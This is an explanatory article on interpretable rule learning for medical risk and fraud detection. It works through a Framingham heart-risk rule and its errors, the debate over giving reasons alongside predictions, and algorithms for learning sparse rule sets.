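# Interpretable rule learning in medicine and fraud detection, and the case for giving reasons with predictions

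## What a classification rule is, shown on coronary heart disease risk

Machine learning programs use past cases to predict new ones. Interpretable rule learning is the branch that produces a handful of if-then rules short enough for a person to read. Researchers have tried such rules on patients at risk of a stroke, suspicious claims for prescription drugs, and loans, where a person usually makes the final decision. Su, Wei and colleagues (2015) argued in *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* that this person often needs to know the reasons for a prediction before accepting it, and that high accuracy alone does not earn trust. The opposing view is that a prediction method which has passed enough tests does not need to give reasons. Following either argument requires knowing what a rule is and how to read a reason from it.

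A rule-learning program starts from a table of past cases, such as patients, with one row per case. Nearly every column is a feature, a recorded fact that is either true or false of the case, like "smokes" or "systolic blood pressure under 140" (systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a reading). Measurements become features once somebody picks a cut-off, so a cholesterol level becomes "cholesterol of at least 160". The last column holds the label, which the program learns to predict. The result is a classifier, a procedure that takes the features of a new case and returns a predicted label.

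### A rule list for a man of 45

A very small classifier opens a 2013 working paper on predicting strokes. Letham, Rudin and colleagues, in *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, wanted to show what their method produces, and took as their illustration the chance that a 45-year-old man develops coronary heart disease within ten years. Their material was the risk inventory of the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of Massachusetts for decades. In plain words, the classifier runs as follows:

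- If he smokes and his total cholesterol is 160 or more (in milligrams per decilitre), his risk is at least 5%.
- Otherwise, if he smokes and his systolic pressure is 140 or more, his risk is at least 5%.
- Otherwise, his risk is under 5%.

This is a rule list, also called a decision list. Reading from the top, the first line that fits the man determines his prediction. The last line, the default rule, has no condition and applies to everyone whom no earlier line fits.

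The order of the first two lines doesn't matter in this list, because both lead to the same answer, but order usually does matter. *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the paper, replaced the heart example with one about passengers on the Titanic. The first line gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, the second gives third-class passengers 44%, the third gives first-class passengers 96%, and everyone else gets 88%. The 44% applies only to women and children in third class, because the first line already covers adult men. If the third-class line came first, it would include the men in third class too, and the chance of survival it gives would be different.

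The heart list uses four feature conditions: smoking twice, cholesterol once and blood pressure once. That count is its sparsity, and a model with a low count is called sparse. In *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, a follow-up with nearly the same title, Su, Wei and colleagues (2016) call sparsity a "mathematical proxy" for how easily people can interpret a rule. The proxy is convenient because a computer can count conditions but can't measure understanding.

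### The same rule without the order

Su and his co-authors borrowed the heart example, crediting a 2012 technical report by Letham's group, but rewrote it as a rule set and reversed it to predict low risk. A rule set consists of clauses, each made up of several feature conditions joined by AND. The clauses are joined by OR, in no particular order, and the prediction is positive if any clause holds. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) gives the pattern as "IF (A AND B) OR (C) THEN D=1." Logicians call this disjunctive normal form (DNF).

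Getting from the list to the set takes a few lines of logic. Let S stand for "smokes", C for "cholesterol of 160 or more" and P for "pressure of 140 or more". Both of the lines that lead to high risk can go into one statement:

High = (S AND C) OR (S AND P)

Low risk is simply the opposite, NOT High. To work out the opposite of a compound statement one needs De Morgan's laws, of which there are two. The opposite of "A or B" is "not A, and not B". The opposite of "A and B" is "not A, or not B". The first law, applied to the OR in the middle, yields:

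Low = NOT (S AND C) AND NOT (S AND P)

The second law then opens up each bracket:

Low = (NOT S OR NOT C) AND (NOT S OR NOT P)

This is already a correct rule for low risk, in the mirror-image form where OR joins the conditions inside a clause and AND joins the clauses (conjunctive normal form, CNF). But NOT S stands in both brackets. If he does not smoke, both brackets are true at once. If he does smoke, both can be true only when NOT C and NOT P both hold. So the statement shrinks to:

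Low = NOT S OR (NOT C AND NOT P)

In the rule set Su and colleagues printed, the man's risk is under 5% if he does not smoke, OR if his cholesterol is under 160 AND his blood pressure is under 140. This rule set agrees with the rule list for every possible man, but it has three feature conditions where the list had four. Sparsity therefore depends as much on how a classifier is written as on the classifier itself.

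### Reading off the reason

In this literature, a reason is the set of feature conditions that made the model give its prediction for a case. Three yes-or-no features divide men into eight groups, and the model classifies five of them as low risk.

| Smokes | Cholesterol 160 or more | Pressure 140 or more | Predicted risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Under 5% | He does not smoke; or, just as good, his cholesterol is under 160 and his pressure under 140 |
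| No | No | Yes | Under 5% | He does not smoke |
| No | Yes | No | Under 5% | He does not smoke |
| No | Yes | Yes | Under 5% | He does not smoke |
| Yes | No | No | Under 5% | His cholesterol is under 160 and his pressure under 140 |
| Yes | No | Yes | At least 5% | He smokes and his pressure is 140 or more |
| Yes | Yes | No | At least 5% | He smokes and his cholesterol is 160 or more |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 5% | He smokes and his cholesterol is 160 or more; or he smokes and his pressure is 140 or more |

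For a low-risk man, the conditions of any clause he satisfies are the reason for his classification. The high-risk men are harder to give a reason for, because they satisfy none of the low-risk rule's clauses. Under the formal definition in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), such cases receive the default label, which hardly gives a doctor a reason to tell the patient. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) treats this as a general weakness, because many learned rule sets cover only a fraction of the possible cases and don't explain the rest.

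When a case falls outside the rule, we can still find a reason by looking at how the clauses fail. A clause fails if any of its conditions fails. The first clause of the low-risk rule has a single condition, so it fails only if the man smokes. The second fails if his cholesterol or blood pressure is too high. One failed condition from each clause therefore makes a complete reason, which gives the bottom three rows of the table. This is easy with two clauses, but with larger rule sets it can be much harder to explain why a case fell outside than why it fell inside. With five clauses of three conditions each, a complete reason may need five failed conditions, and there are up to 3⁵ = 243 ways to choose them.

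A patient may also want to know what would have to be different for the prediction to change. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* calls this a contrastive explanation and distinguishes it from the first kind of reason. The smoker in the last row has high cholesterol and high blood pressure. Smoking and high cholesterol are together enough to put him at high risk, but lowering only his cholesterol would not change the prediction, because smoking and high blood pressure would still be enough. The prediction would change only if he stopped smoking or lowered both readings.

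Letham and colleagues warn that rules of this kind generally pick out factors that are associated with the outcome and do not necessarily cause it, so the rule should not be read as medical advice. One rule list for diabetes risk, from a questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), has a line that puts patients who take a certain arthritis drug at low risk, but that is not a reason to prescribe the drug. Smoking does damage the heart, but on the day a man stops, "smokes" becomes false and the prediction flips, even though his arteries are the same as the day before. NICE, which advises the health service in England, warns in its guideline *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) that risk tools may underestimate the risk of people who have recently stopped smoking.

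### Models that nobody can read this way

With three yes-or-no features, one could write out any classifier as a table of eight rows, however complicated its inner workings. Real problems have more features. For their stroke model, Letham's group had records of 4,146 different drugs and conditions, too many to list every combination. A sparse rule stays readable at that size because it uses only a few of them.

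An opaque model is one whose workings a person cannot follow directly. Neural networks are the standard example, because they pass the features through many layers of weighted sums. A random forest is also opaque, although it consists of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) points out that each tree works by rules, while the forest decides by a weighted vote of all the trees. Reading any one tree therefore does not explain the forest's decision.

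A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's prediction that a second method produces afterwards. One such method trains a small, readable model to imitate the opaque one. Su and colleagues mention both this approach and learning a readable model directly from data. When a rule set makes the prediction itself, the clause that holds is the reason for the prediction, but when the rule set only imitates another model, the clause may be a good or bad guess at that model's reason.

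### Checking the rule against the Framingham sheet

None of this guarantees that the rule is right about coronary heart disease risk. Anyone can check it here, because the Framingham researchers published a method for calculating the same risk by hand.

For *Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease Using Risk Factor Categories* (1998), Wilson, D'Agostino and colleagues followed 2,489 men and 2,856 women for twelve years. Coronary heart disease, which here includes angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart) as well as heart attacks and deaths, developed in 383 of the men and 227 of the women. The researchers fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor adds to the risk when the others stay the same, and turned its coefficients into points. The doctor adds up the points and looks up the total. The *Coronary Disease Risk Prediction Score Sheet for Men* has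 six entries: age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol (the "good" kind, which lowers the score when it is high), blood pressure, diabetes and smoking.

Suppose a 45-year-old man has a cholesterol of 250, an HDL level of 45 to 59 and a blood pressure under 130 over 85, and he neither smokes nor has diabetes. His age and cholesterol add 2 points each, and the other factors add none. His total of 4 points means a ten-year risk of 7%, but the rule puts his risk under 5% because he does not smoke.

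He is not unusual. A man needs 2 points or fewer to stay under 5% on the sheet, and being 45 already gives him 2. A cholesterol of 200 adds one more, which brings the non-smoker to exactly 5%. The table below gives the range of risks on the sheet for all eight kinds of man, assuming an HDL level of 45 to 59, no diabetes, and a diastolic pressure (the lower number) that does not raise the score.

| | Does not smoke | Smokes |
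|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol under 160, pressure under 140 | 2–3% (rule: under 5%) | 3–4% (rule: under 5%) |
| Cholesterol under 160, pressure 140 or more | 3–4% (rule: under 5%) | 5–7% (rule: at least 5%) |
| Cholesterol 160 or more, pressure under 140 | 4–10% (rule: under 5%) | 7–16% (rule: at least 5%) |
| Cholesterol 160 or more, pressure 140 or more | 7–16% (rule: under 5%) | 10–25% (rule: at least 5%) |

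For smokers, this short rule matches the sheet in every row. For non-smokers, it starts making errors as soon as cholesterol passes 160, and it is wrong about every non-smoking man for whom both readings are high.

Letham and colleagues specify only that the rule is for a 45-year-old male, but fixing his HDL level and diabetes status would not make the rule agree with the score sheet for every such man. Consider two 45-year-old men with a cholesterol of 180 and the same HDL level and diabetes status. One smokes and has a blood pressure of 120; the other does not smoke and has a blood pressure of 150. The sheet gives 2 points for smoking and 2 for a pressure of 140 to 159, so the men have equal scores. Yet the rule puts the smoker's risk at 5% or more and the other man's below 5%. The points are equal because the measured effects are nearly equal, not because of rounding. Among the men in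 Wilson and colleagues' study, smoking multiplied the risk by 1.68 and a pressure in that range multiplied it by 1.67.

Five per cent is also a low threshold for a man of this age. On the sheet, the average ten-year risk at 45 to 49 is 11%, and even a man who does well on every factor has a 4% risk. The rule puts every non-smoker of 45 below 5%. Wilson and his co-authors illustrate their sheet with a diabetic non-smoker of 55 who has a cholesterol of 250, a blood pressure of 146 over 88 and a fairly low HDL level, and they calculate his risk as 31%. At 45, the same man would score 9 points, a risk of 20%, but the rule would still put him under 5% because he does not smoke.

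The rule can be corrected, but it becomes longer. For men with an ordinary HDL level and no diabetes, this rule set matches the sheet's 5% cutoff exactly: a man is at low risk if he does not smoke AND his cholesterol is under 160; OR if his cholesterol is under 160 AND his pressure is under 140; OR if he does not smoke AND his cholesterol is under 200 AND his pressure is under 130. This version has seven conditions, compared with three in the printed one, and still leaves out HDL and diabetes. Letham's group presented their list as one accurate list among possibly many, gave no error rate for it, and used it to show readers what a rule list looks like.

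Newer tools have replaced the Framingham sheet. US doctors now have the PREVENT equations, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026). The European Society of Cardiology (2025) recommends SCORE2, with a separate version for people aged 70 and over, and NICE recommends QRISK3. A 5% threshold can still decide treatment, since the new US guideline recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs from a ten-year risk of 5%, as Khan and Eaton report in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (2026). However, PREVENT also counts strokes, so its percentages are not interchangeable with Framingham's.

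A doctor who told the man with a cholesterol of 250 that his risk was low because he did not smoke would be reporting the model's reason correctly but misleading him. The rule does not use cholesterol or blood pressure for non-smokers, and it does not use HDL or diabetes for anyone. These omissions are not apparent from the reason itself, which a doctor would readily accept. But finding the fault took only one printed sheet and some addition, because the whole rule fits in two lines and anyone can see what is missing. A test on patient records could also have found it, and would have worked equally well on an opaque model, provided the records included enough non-smokers with high cholesterol or high blood pressure.

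## Why accuracy may not be enough for the person who decides

Since tests can find a model's errors too, the demand for reasons needs an argument of its own. Su and colleagues gave one in the introduction to their 2015 paper. It has four premises:

1. In fields such as medicine and business, a person sees the model's prediction and makes the final decision.
2. That person often needs to understand the reasons for a prediction before accepting it.
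3. High accuracy without reasons is therefore not enough for the person to trust the model.
4. The features in a sparse rule are the key reasons for its predictions, and people can easily understand them.

If all four hold, a learning program should look for rules that are short as well as accurate. Su's group set out to build such a program.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people need reasons, which the paper supports with two examples, a doctor and a fraud auditor, but no data. "Need" could mean that doctors refuse predictions that come without reasons, which researchers could check by asking or watching them. It could also mean that doctors who accept such predictions make worse decisions, and asking them would not settle that.

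The 2016 version by Su and colleagues lists more aims: trust, adoption, safety, auditing and debugging. Some of these have little to do with the person who decides. A programmer debugging a rule set reads all of it, while a doctor wants the one clause that applies to the patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the programmer's understanding global and the doctor's local. They suggest that global understanding matters for finding bias or doing science, and local understanding for justifying a single decision.

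Su's group also drew on a 2014 position paper by the computer scientist Alex Freitas. He objected that researchers judged classifiers almost entirely by accuracy, and argued that they should also judge comprehensibility, though not by a model's size alone. He also discussed monotonicity constraints, which force a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature rises, so that higher cholesterol, for example, could never lower a man's predicted risk. Users accept these models more readily because the models fit what they already believe, but this helps only if the belief is true of the patients in question.

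### What people do with a reason

Su and colleagues mention three ways a doctor uses the factors behind a prediction: to compare them with what they already know, to take the correct action, and to talk to the patient. For fraud, they mention one use, justifying a further audit. A reason that is good enough for one of these uses can be useless for another.

A doctor can check a prediction only if it uses features the doctor knows something about. Su's group checked a rule for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, and noted that the low vocal frequencies it requires agree with earlier findings about patients' voices. However, the same clause requires a "recurrence period density entropy" below 0.480, which few neurologists will be able to judge. The doctor must also know something that the training data did not show. That might be a fact about this patient or about medicine,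 as when a learned rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of dying.

A doctor talking to a patient needs a reason in plain words that truthfully describes how the prediction was made. But the patient will probably hear it as an explanation of what causes their risk. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) describe a cardiologist who tells a patient that the SCORE2 calculator rates them as high risk. The patient wants to know why and what they can do about it, and both questions are about causes.

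An auditor has to persuade other people, so the reason must be something they can check against the records, but it doesn't have to be a cause. If a pharmacy billed for drugs after the patient had died, the date of death is an excellent reason to open the file, even though it did not cause any fraud. A clause can start an investigation but not finish it. Investigators must document their evidence and a convincing chain of reasoning, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating credit card investigations, and they may have to explain the case to the police. Explaining a flag to the customer is more delicate, as *The role of XAI in fraud detection of insurance claims* (2023) acknowledges. The same reason that lets an honest customer correct a mistake can help a dishonest one avoid the next flag.

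### A predictor need not be a cause

A doctor needs the most from a reason when choosing an action, because the reason must then identify a cause that somebody can change, but the features in a learned rule are not necessarily causes.

Carriero and colleagues showed how much predictors and causes can differ by simulating patients, so that they knew every cause. In the simulation, smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure, age and diabetes each cause kidney disease. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. The researchers trained an opaque model on 20,000 hospital patients from the simulation, giving it smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. On 100,000 further patients it reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it ranked a random patient with kidney disease above a random patient without it 80% of the time. They then applied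 SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature.

Insulin, which does not affect the kidneys in this world, had the strongest association with the predictions. Smoking, a real cause of kidney disease, mattered least because blood pressure already carried almost the same information. Older patients got lower predicted risks, even though ageing harms the kidneys. This happened because all the patients were in hospital, and both old age and kidney disease bring people there. Young patients have fewer other reasons to be in hospital, so kidney disease is more common among them. Using this pattern was therefore correct for hospital patients.

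Some invented round numbers show why the insulin result is no guide to treatment. Take 1,000 patients, 200 of them diabetic. Kidney disease affects 40% of the diabetics and 10% of the others. Half of the diabetics take insulin, and nobody else does. A rule consisting of the single condition "takes insulin" picks out 100 patients, of whom 40 are ill. Among the remaining 900, 120 are ill (40 diabetics and 80 others). So the rule separates the groups well:

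P(ill | insulin) = 40/100 = 40%

P(ill | no insulin) = 120/900 ≈ 13%

The doctor's question is what would happen if everyone took insulin, or if nobody did. Statisticians mark this kind of question with the word "do":

P(ill | do(insulin)) = P(ill | do(no insulin)) = (80 + 80)/1,000 = 16%

If doctors stopped all insulin treatment, 160 people would still have kidney disease, but the rule would no longer flag any of them. The patients with diabetes would also be much worse off.

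The rule "takes insulin" is completely readable, but that does not help here. Carriero and colleagues say their conclusion also holds for fully transparent models. Some models estimate the effect of a treatment, but the assumptions behind such an estimate typically hold for at most one feature, the treatment itself, so the other conditions in the model are still only predictors.

Clinicians sometimes notice this problem. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German professionals who treat heart patients and showed them what-if scenarios for a patient whose heart failure might be about to get worse. Each scenario changed some blood values until the predicted risk fell. One cardiologist worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt somebody to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong step. Yet six of the 15 saw the scenarios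 as a possible guide to treatment, and one said they showed which therapies to pursue.

### Goals that nobody has fully written down

Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument for giving reasons does not rely on trust. They say people need an explanation when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that the goal given to the computer leaves out something people care about. They distinguish this from uncertainty, as in an estimate of a missile's position, where engineers can calculate how large the error is likely to be. An error rate can't account for a part of the goal that the designers left out.

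One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep taking the drugs. Such a system could pass every test of cholesterol control and still recommend poor treatments. Another is a lender who wants a fair classifier but can't fully express "fair" in code. A doctor or lender who can read the reasons for a prediction might notice what the system's goal left out, but only if they think of something the rule doesn't mention.

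By the same argument, some predictions don't need reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim say explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples of systems that work without explanations include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The need for reasons therefore depends more on the problem than on the person. Deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, which a biopsy can later confirm, is close to a complete problem, while deciding which patients to treat first is not, because people disagree about what the goal should be.

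### The case for tested accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London criticised the demand for explanations in medicine. He argues that people expect experts to explain the causes behind their advice because experts in fields like structural engineering can do so, but that doctors know much less about causes. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), a reply to London and others, repeats two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

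London also argues that good explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic breast cancer operations, because a theory of the disease implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. They could have given any patient a clear reason for the operation, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London adds that doctors' judgements are often opaque, even to the doctors, and that a computer model's accuracy is easier to measure and improve.

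London's alternative is to treat a model somewhat like a drug. Regulators would limit it to the tasks for which developers had validated it, and before doctors used it, trials would compare it with standard care and measure patients' outcomes. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, choosing the readable model means missing five more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for such losses.

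Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued similarly in 2021 for rigorous validation instead of explanations of single predictions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the objection in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* before answering it. The objection is that explanations may help people understand a model's general behaviour, but a doctor with one patient often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition.

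Part of this objection applies only to post-hoc methods, not to rules that make the prediction themselves. The point about intuition still applies to such rules, because a misleading reason, like "he does not smoke" in the short heart rule, can sound sensible.

### Replies, and the premises that survive

Hatherley and colleagues answer that accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on the predictions. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts and users who find the program opaque are especially prone to this. In the cancer example, suppose doctors act on 95% of the readable model's correct alarms but only 85% of the opaque model's. The readable model then leads to treatment for about 81 of every 100 patients with cancer (85 × 0.95), and the opaque one for about 77 (90 × 0.85). The opaque model leads to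 treatment for more of these patients only if doctors act on its correct alarms more than about 94% as often as on the readable model's (85/90 ≈ 0.94).

These figures are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones. The argument is also weaker against London's position than it seems, because the trials he asks for would measure outcomes in patients whose doctors were free to ignore the model, and a model that doctors ignored would do badly in them. The argument does count against anyone who would use a model because of its accuracy alone.

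Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining "a false dichotomy", since developers can do both. They also reject the comparison with drugs, arguing that only specialists may operate a radiography machine because complex tools fail in ways that their users must understand. They reply that the doubts about intuition in explaining single predictions apply mostly to images. If a method highlights a patch of a scan, the doctor can't know whether the model responded to the kidney in it or to something else. A patient's glucose or body mass index has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it makes sense as a reason. This favours sparse rules, which usually use named features like these.

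They also suggest that explanations would let developers discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. But in Carriero's simulation, a reviewer who saw the predicted risk of kidney disease fall with age might well have discarded the model, although it described hospital patients correctly. A monotonicity constraint on age would have blocked the pattern automatically.

Two other replies move the argument away from diagnosis. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, but argues that fairness requires an explanation when a model helps to allocate medical resources. A patient who doesn't get a bed has a claim to know why, even if the model is usually right. The philosopher Grote thinks opacity matters when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work beyond the data it was built on, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions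 with it. He prefers models that are interpretable by design to relying on post-hoc explanations or on tested reliability alone.

One of Su's four premises is that a person makes the final decision. This is true in most of medicine, and *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* reports that regulations require it for financial fraud. In practice, though, people decide only the cases that reach them. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud detection system that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day, with at most 200 milliseconds for each. About 0.08% of them, some 3,400 a day, are fraudulent, and analysts review only the transactions that the system flags.

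The premise that a sparse rule supplies reasons also holds, if "reason" means the conditions that produced the prediction. But accuracy can sometimes earn trust without reasons, as aspirin and lithium show. Whether the decision maker needs reasons depends on the use. An auditor needs them to justify an audit. A doctor who has information that the model lacks can use them to catch an error. To choose a treatment, the doctor needs separate evidence about what the treatment does, which a rule's reasons don't provide.

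### What clinicians and fraud investigators ask for

Su's claim about need can also be read as a claim about what people demand, and recent interviews give it mixed support. All 15 participants in the study by Haas and colleagues thought that explanations made the tool more valuable, but they were much less keen on short rules. The researchers explained one patient's prediction with a SHAP bar chart, a table of what-if scenarios, and a rule with two conditions. Twelve participants ranked the bar chart first and ten ranked the rule last. Ten found the rule too simple, and one doctor said it didn't help because it stated something the doctor already knew.

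That result is a problem for anyone who uses sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, and it supports Freitas's warning about size. The participants found the rule quick to read, and some could imagine using it in a discharge letter or showing it to a non-specialist, but they wanted to see the rest of the patient's blood values. However, the study did not test the rule sets that Su's group had in mind. The rule was a post-hoc explanation of a random forest, it covered every risk from 67% to 100%, and the participants saw only one example of it.

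Interviews about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) gave a different result. Most of the clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as somebody guaranteed high accuracy. Several said there is no time in an emergency to think about a computer's reasoning. A few did want explanations, partly to learn where an algorithm was weak. The guarantee matters because a clinician who doubts the accuracy has more use for a reason.

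Patients' answers also change with the question. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* compares two studies. In one, dermatology patients weighed several properties of a system and gave explainability 26.6% of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. In the other, members of British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system for health care, and 86% to 92% chose accuracy.

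Clinicians usually find explanations useful. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, clinicians judged explanations useful in practice in 20 of the 22 assessments of this. They agree less about which explanations are good. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians rated explanations from three methods for predictions about who would need hospital care. Agreement between any two clinicians was below 0.4 for every method, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so one format is unlikely to suit everybody.

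Much less is known about fraud investigators. For *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025), researchers interviewed four professionals, who worried that opaque systems make fraud harder to detect. Their concern was about the systems being audited, so it tells us little about what an investigator wants from a prediction. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* argues that analysts need to see which features led to a flag so that they can overrule wrong ones faster, and that compliance officers need to reconstruct any blocking decision afterwards. But these claims come from the researchers' own analysis of the roles, not from a survey. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Financial Crimes Detection* (2026), a position paper, argues that current tools explain too little for the people who work with them.

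A clinician can want an explanation and rate it highly without deciding any better, so such preferences are weaker evidence for giving reasons than better decisions would be. None of the 15 people in the German interviews used an explanation to treat a patient. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends giving people the same predictions with and without explanations and counting how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice. Explanations can improve one and worsen the other. In an experiment that Haas and colleagues cite, radiologists who saw explanations made more accurate diagnoses overall but overruled the model's mistakes less often.

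## How a sparse rule is learned from data

In this literature, programs search past cases for short rules that make few mistakes. The search method affects which reasons a doctor or auditor later reads, and in some tests it produced a rule with no reasons at all.

### From measurements to features

The conditions in a rule must be true or false, so numbers such as blood pressure have to be converted into true-or-false features. For their 2016 tests, Su and colleagues split every measurement at ten thresholds, which they set at quantiles of the data so that about the same number of cases fell between one threshold and the next. Each threshold gives two features, such as "pressure under 140" and "pressure of 140 or more", so one measurement becomes 20 features.

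These cut-offs come from the patients in the table, not from medical guidelines. If a tenth of those patients had a blood pressure under 113, then 113 becomes a candidate, and 140 may not be among the ten. Learned rules therefore often contain unusual numbers.

The number of possible rules grows very fast with the number of features. A data set of voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease has 22 numerical measurements, which yield 440 features. About 14 million clauses contain exactly three of these features, and a rule set can combine several clauses. Even finding the best single clause is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast on every data set.

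### The price of a condition

The search needs a score for every candidate rule. The score that Su and colleagues proposed in 2015 adds two things:

cost = total error + θ × number of feature conditions

The Greek letter θ (theta) is the penalty for each condition in a rule. The program looks for the rule with the lowest sum of total error and penalties. An extra condition is therefore worth adding if it lowers the total error by more than θ, which means by more than 0.1 when θ is 0.1 and by more than 5 when θ is 5. The user controls the length of the rule by setting θ.

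The simplest total error is the number of wrong predictions. Su's group also defined a finer measure. For each case, they ask how many changes to the rule would make its prediction right, where a change means adding or removing one condition. The smallest number of changes that works is the error for that case. (Mathematicians call this a Hamming distance.) The paper derives it for the mirror-image form of the rule, and De Morgan's laws carry it over to rule sets:

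- If the rule misses a patient who became ill, at least one clause has to hold for him. Count the conditions he fails in each clause. The smallest count is the error.
- If the rule flags a patient who stayed healthy, every clause has to fail for him. One change is enough to stop a clause, so the error is the number of clauses that hold.

Here are six invented patients and a rule set with two clauses. It predicts heart disease if a man smokes and his blood pressure is 140 or more, or if he has diabetes and is over 60.

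| Patient | Smokes | Pressure 140 or more | Diabetes | Over 60 | Became ill | Rule predicts illness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 (remove the pressure condition) |
| 3 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | 2 (remove both conditions from either clause) |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2 (stop both clauses) |
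| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 (stop the diabetes clause) |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0 |

The rule is wrong about four patients, and the errors total 6. With θ at 0.1, its four conditions add 0.4, bringing the sum to 6.4. A plain count of mistakes would treat patients 2 and 3 alike, but this finer measure reflects that the rule is close to being right about patient 2, which helps a program that improves a rule in small steps.

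The much shorter rule "Smokes" does better. It is wrong only about patients 3 and 4, and one change would fix either error, so its penalty is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. If the program may use only these four features and not their opposites, no rule with at least one condition can have a lower penalty, because every such rule misses patient 3, who has none of the features, and wrongly flags patient 4, who has all of them.

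### Half a condition

For each clause, the learning algorithm must either include each feature (1) or leave it out (0). There are too many combinations to try them all, so a standard approach is to relax the problem by letting each choice take any value from 0 to 1, as if a clause could contain 0.3 of a condition. If the quantity to be minimized is also a simple sum, the result is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many thousands of choices.

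The relaxation works well for a single clause, and under some conditions its best solution contains only whole numbers. When Su and colleagues relaxed a whole rule set at once, using the plain count of mistakes, the solutions tended to contain many fractions and the errors could all be close to zero. They suspected that the cause was a difference in how the program handles AND and OR.

A rule set with two clauses shows how bad the gap can be. Suppose each clause includes every available condition at half weight. For an ill patient, the relaxed program counts each clause as half true, and the two halves add up to one true clause, so it scores him as correctly flagged. For a healthy patient, it adds up the half-conditions he fails. Every feature comes with its opposite, so every patient fails half of all the conditions. Two failed half-conditions are enough to make a clause false, so the program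 counts both clauses as false and scores him as correct too. It therefore reports no errors on any data, even though the rule can't distinguish one patient from another.

### Improving a rule one clause at a time

Su's group got better results by giving the linear program one clause at a time and using the finer error measure. The two algorithms they built this way start from a rule learned by set covering, an older method that works in a single pass. It learns one clause, removes the ill patients that clause catches, learns the next clause from the remaining patients, and so on. Unlike set covering, the new algorithms go back to earlier clauses.

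Block coordinate descent updates one clause and leaves the others as they are. It first sets aside the ill patients whom another clause already catches, because the updated clause doesn't need to catch them too. Then it relearns the clause from the remaining ill patients and all the healthy patients relevant to that clause. The program tries this for each clause in turn, keeps whichever update gives the lowest objective value, and repeats the process for at most 100 rounds.

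Alternating minimization updates all the clauses together by switching between two steps. One step determines what each clause should output for each patient. For a healthy patient, every clause should be false. For an ill patient, only one clause needs to be true, so the program assigns the patient to the clause in which he fails the fewest conditions. The other step relearns each clause from the ill patients assigned to it and all the healthy patients.

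Alternating minimization needs one round on the six patients. Patients 1 and 2 go to the smoking clause. Patient 3 is equally far from both clauses, so the tie-break assigns him to the diabetes clause. Relearning the smoking clause from patients 1 and 2 and the three healthy men shortens it to "smokes". No condition can help the diabetes clause cover patient 3, so switching that clause off gives the lowest objective value. The program does this with a dummy condition that is never true and can carry little or no penalty. The objective value falls from 6.4 to 2.1.

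Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best rule. Each can stop at a rule that its own steps can't improve, even though a better rule exists.

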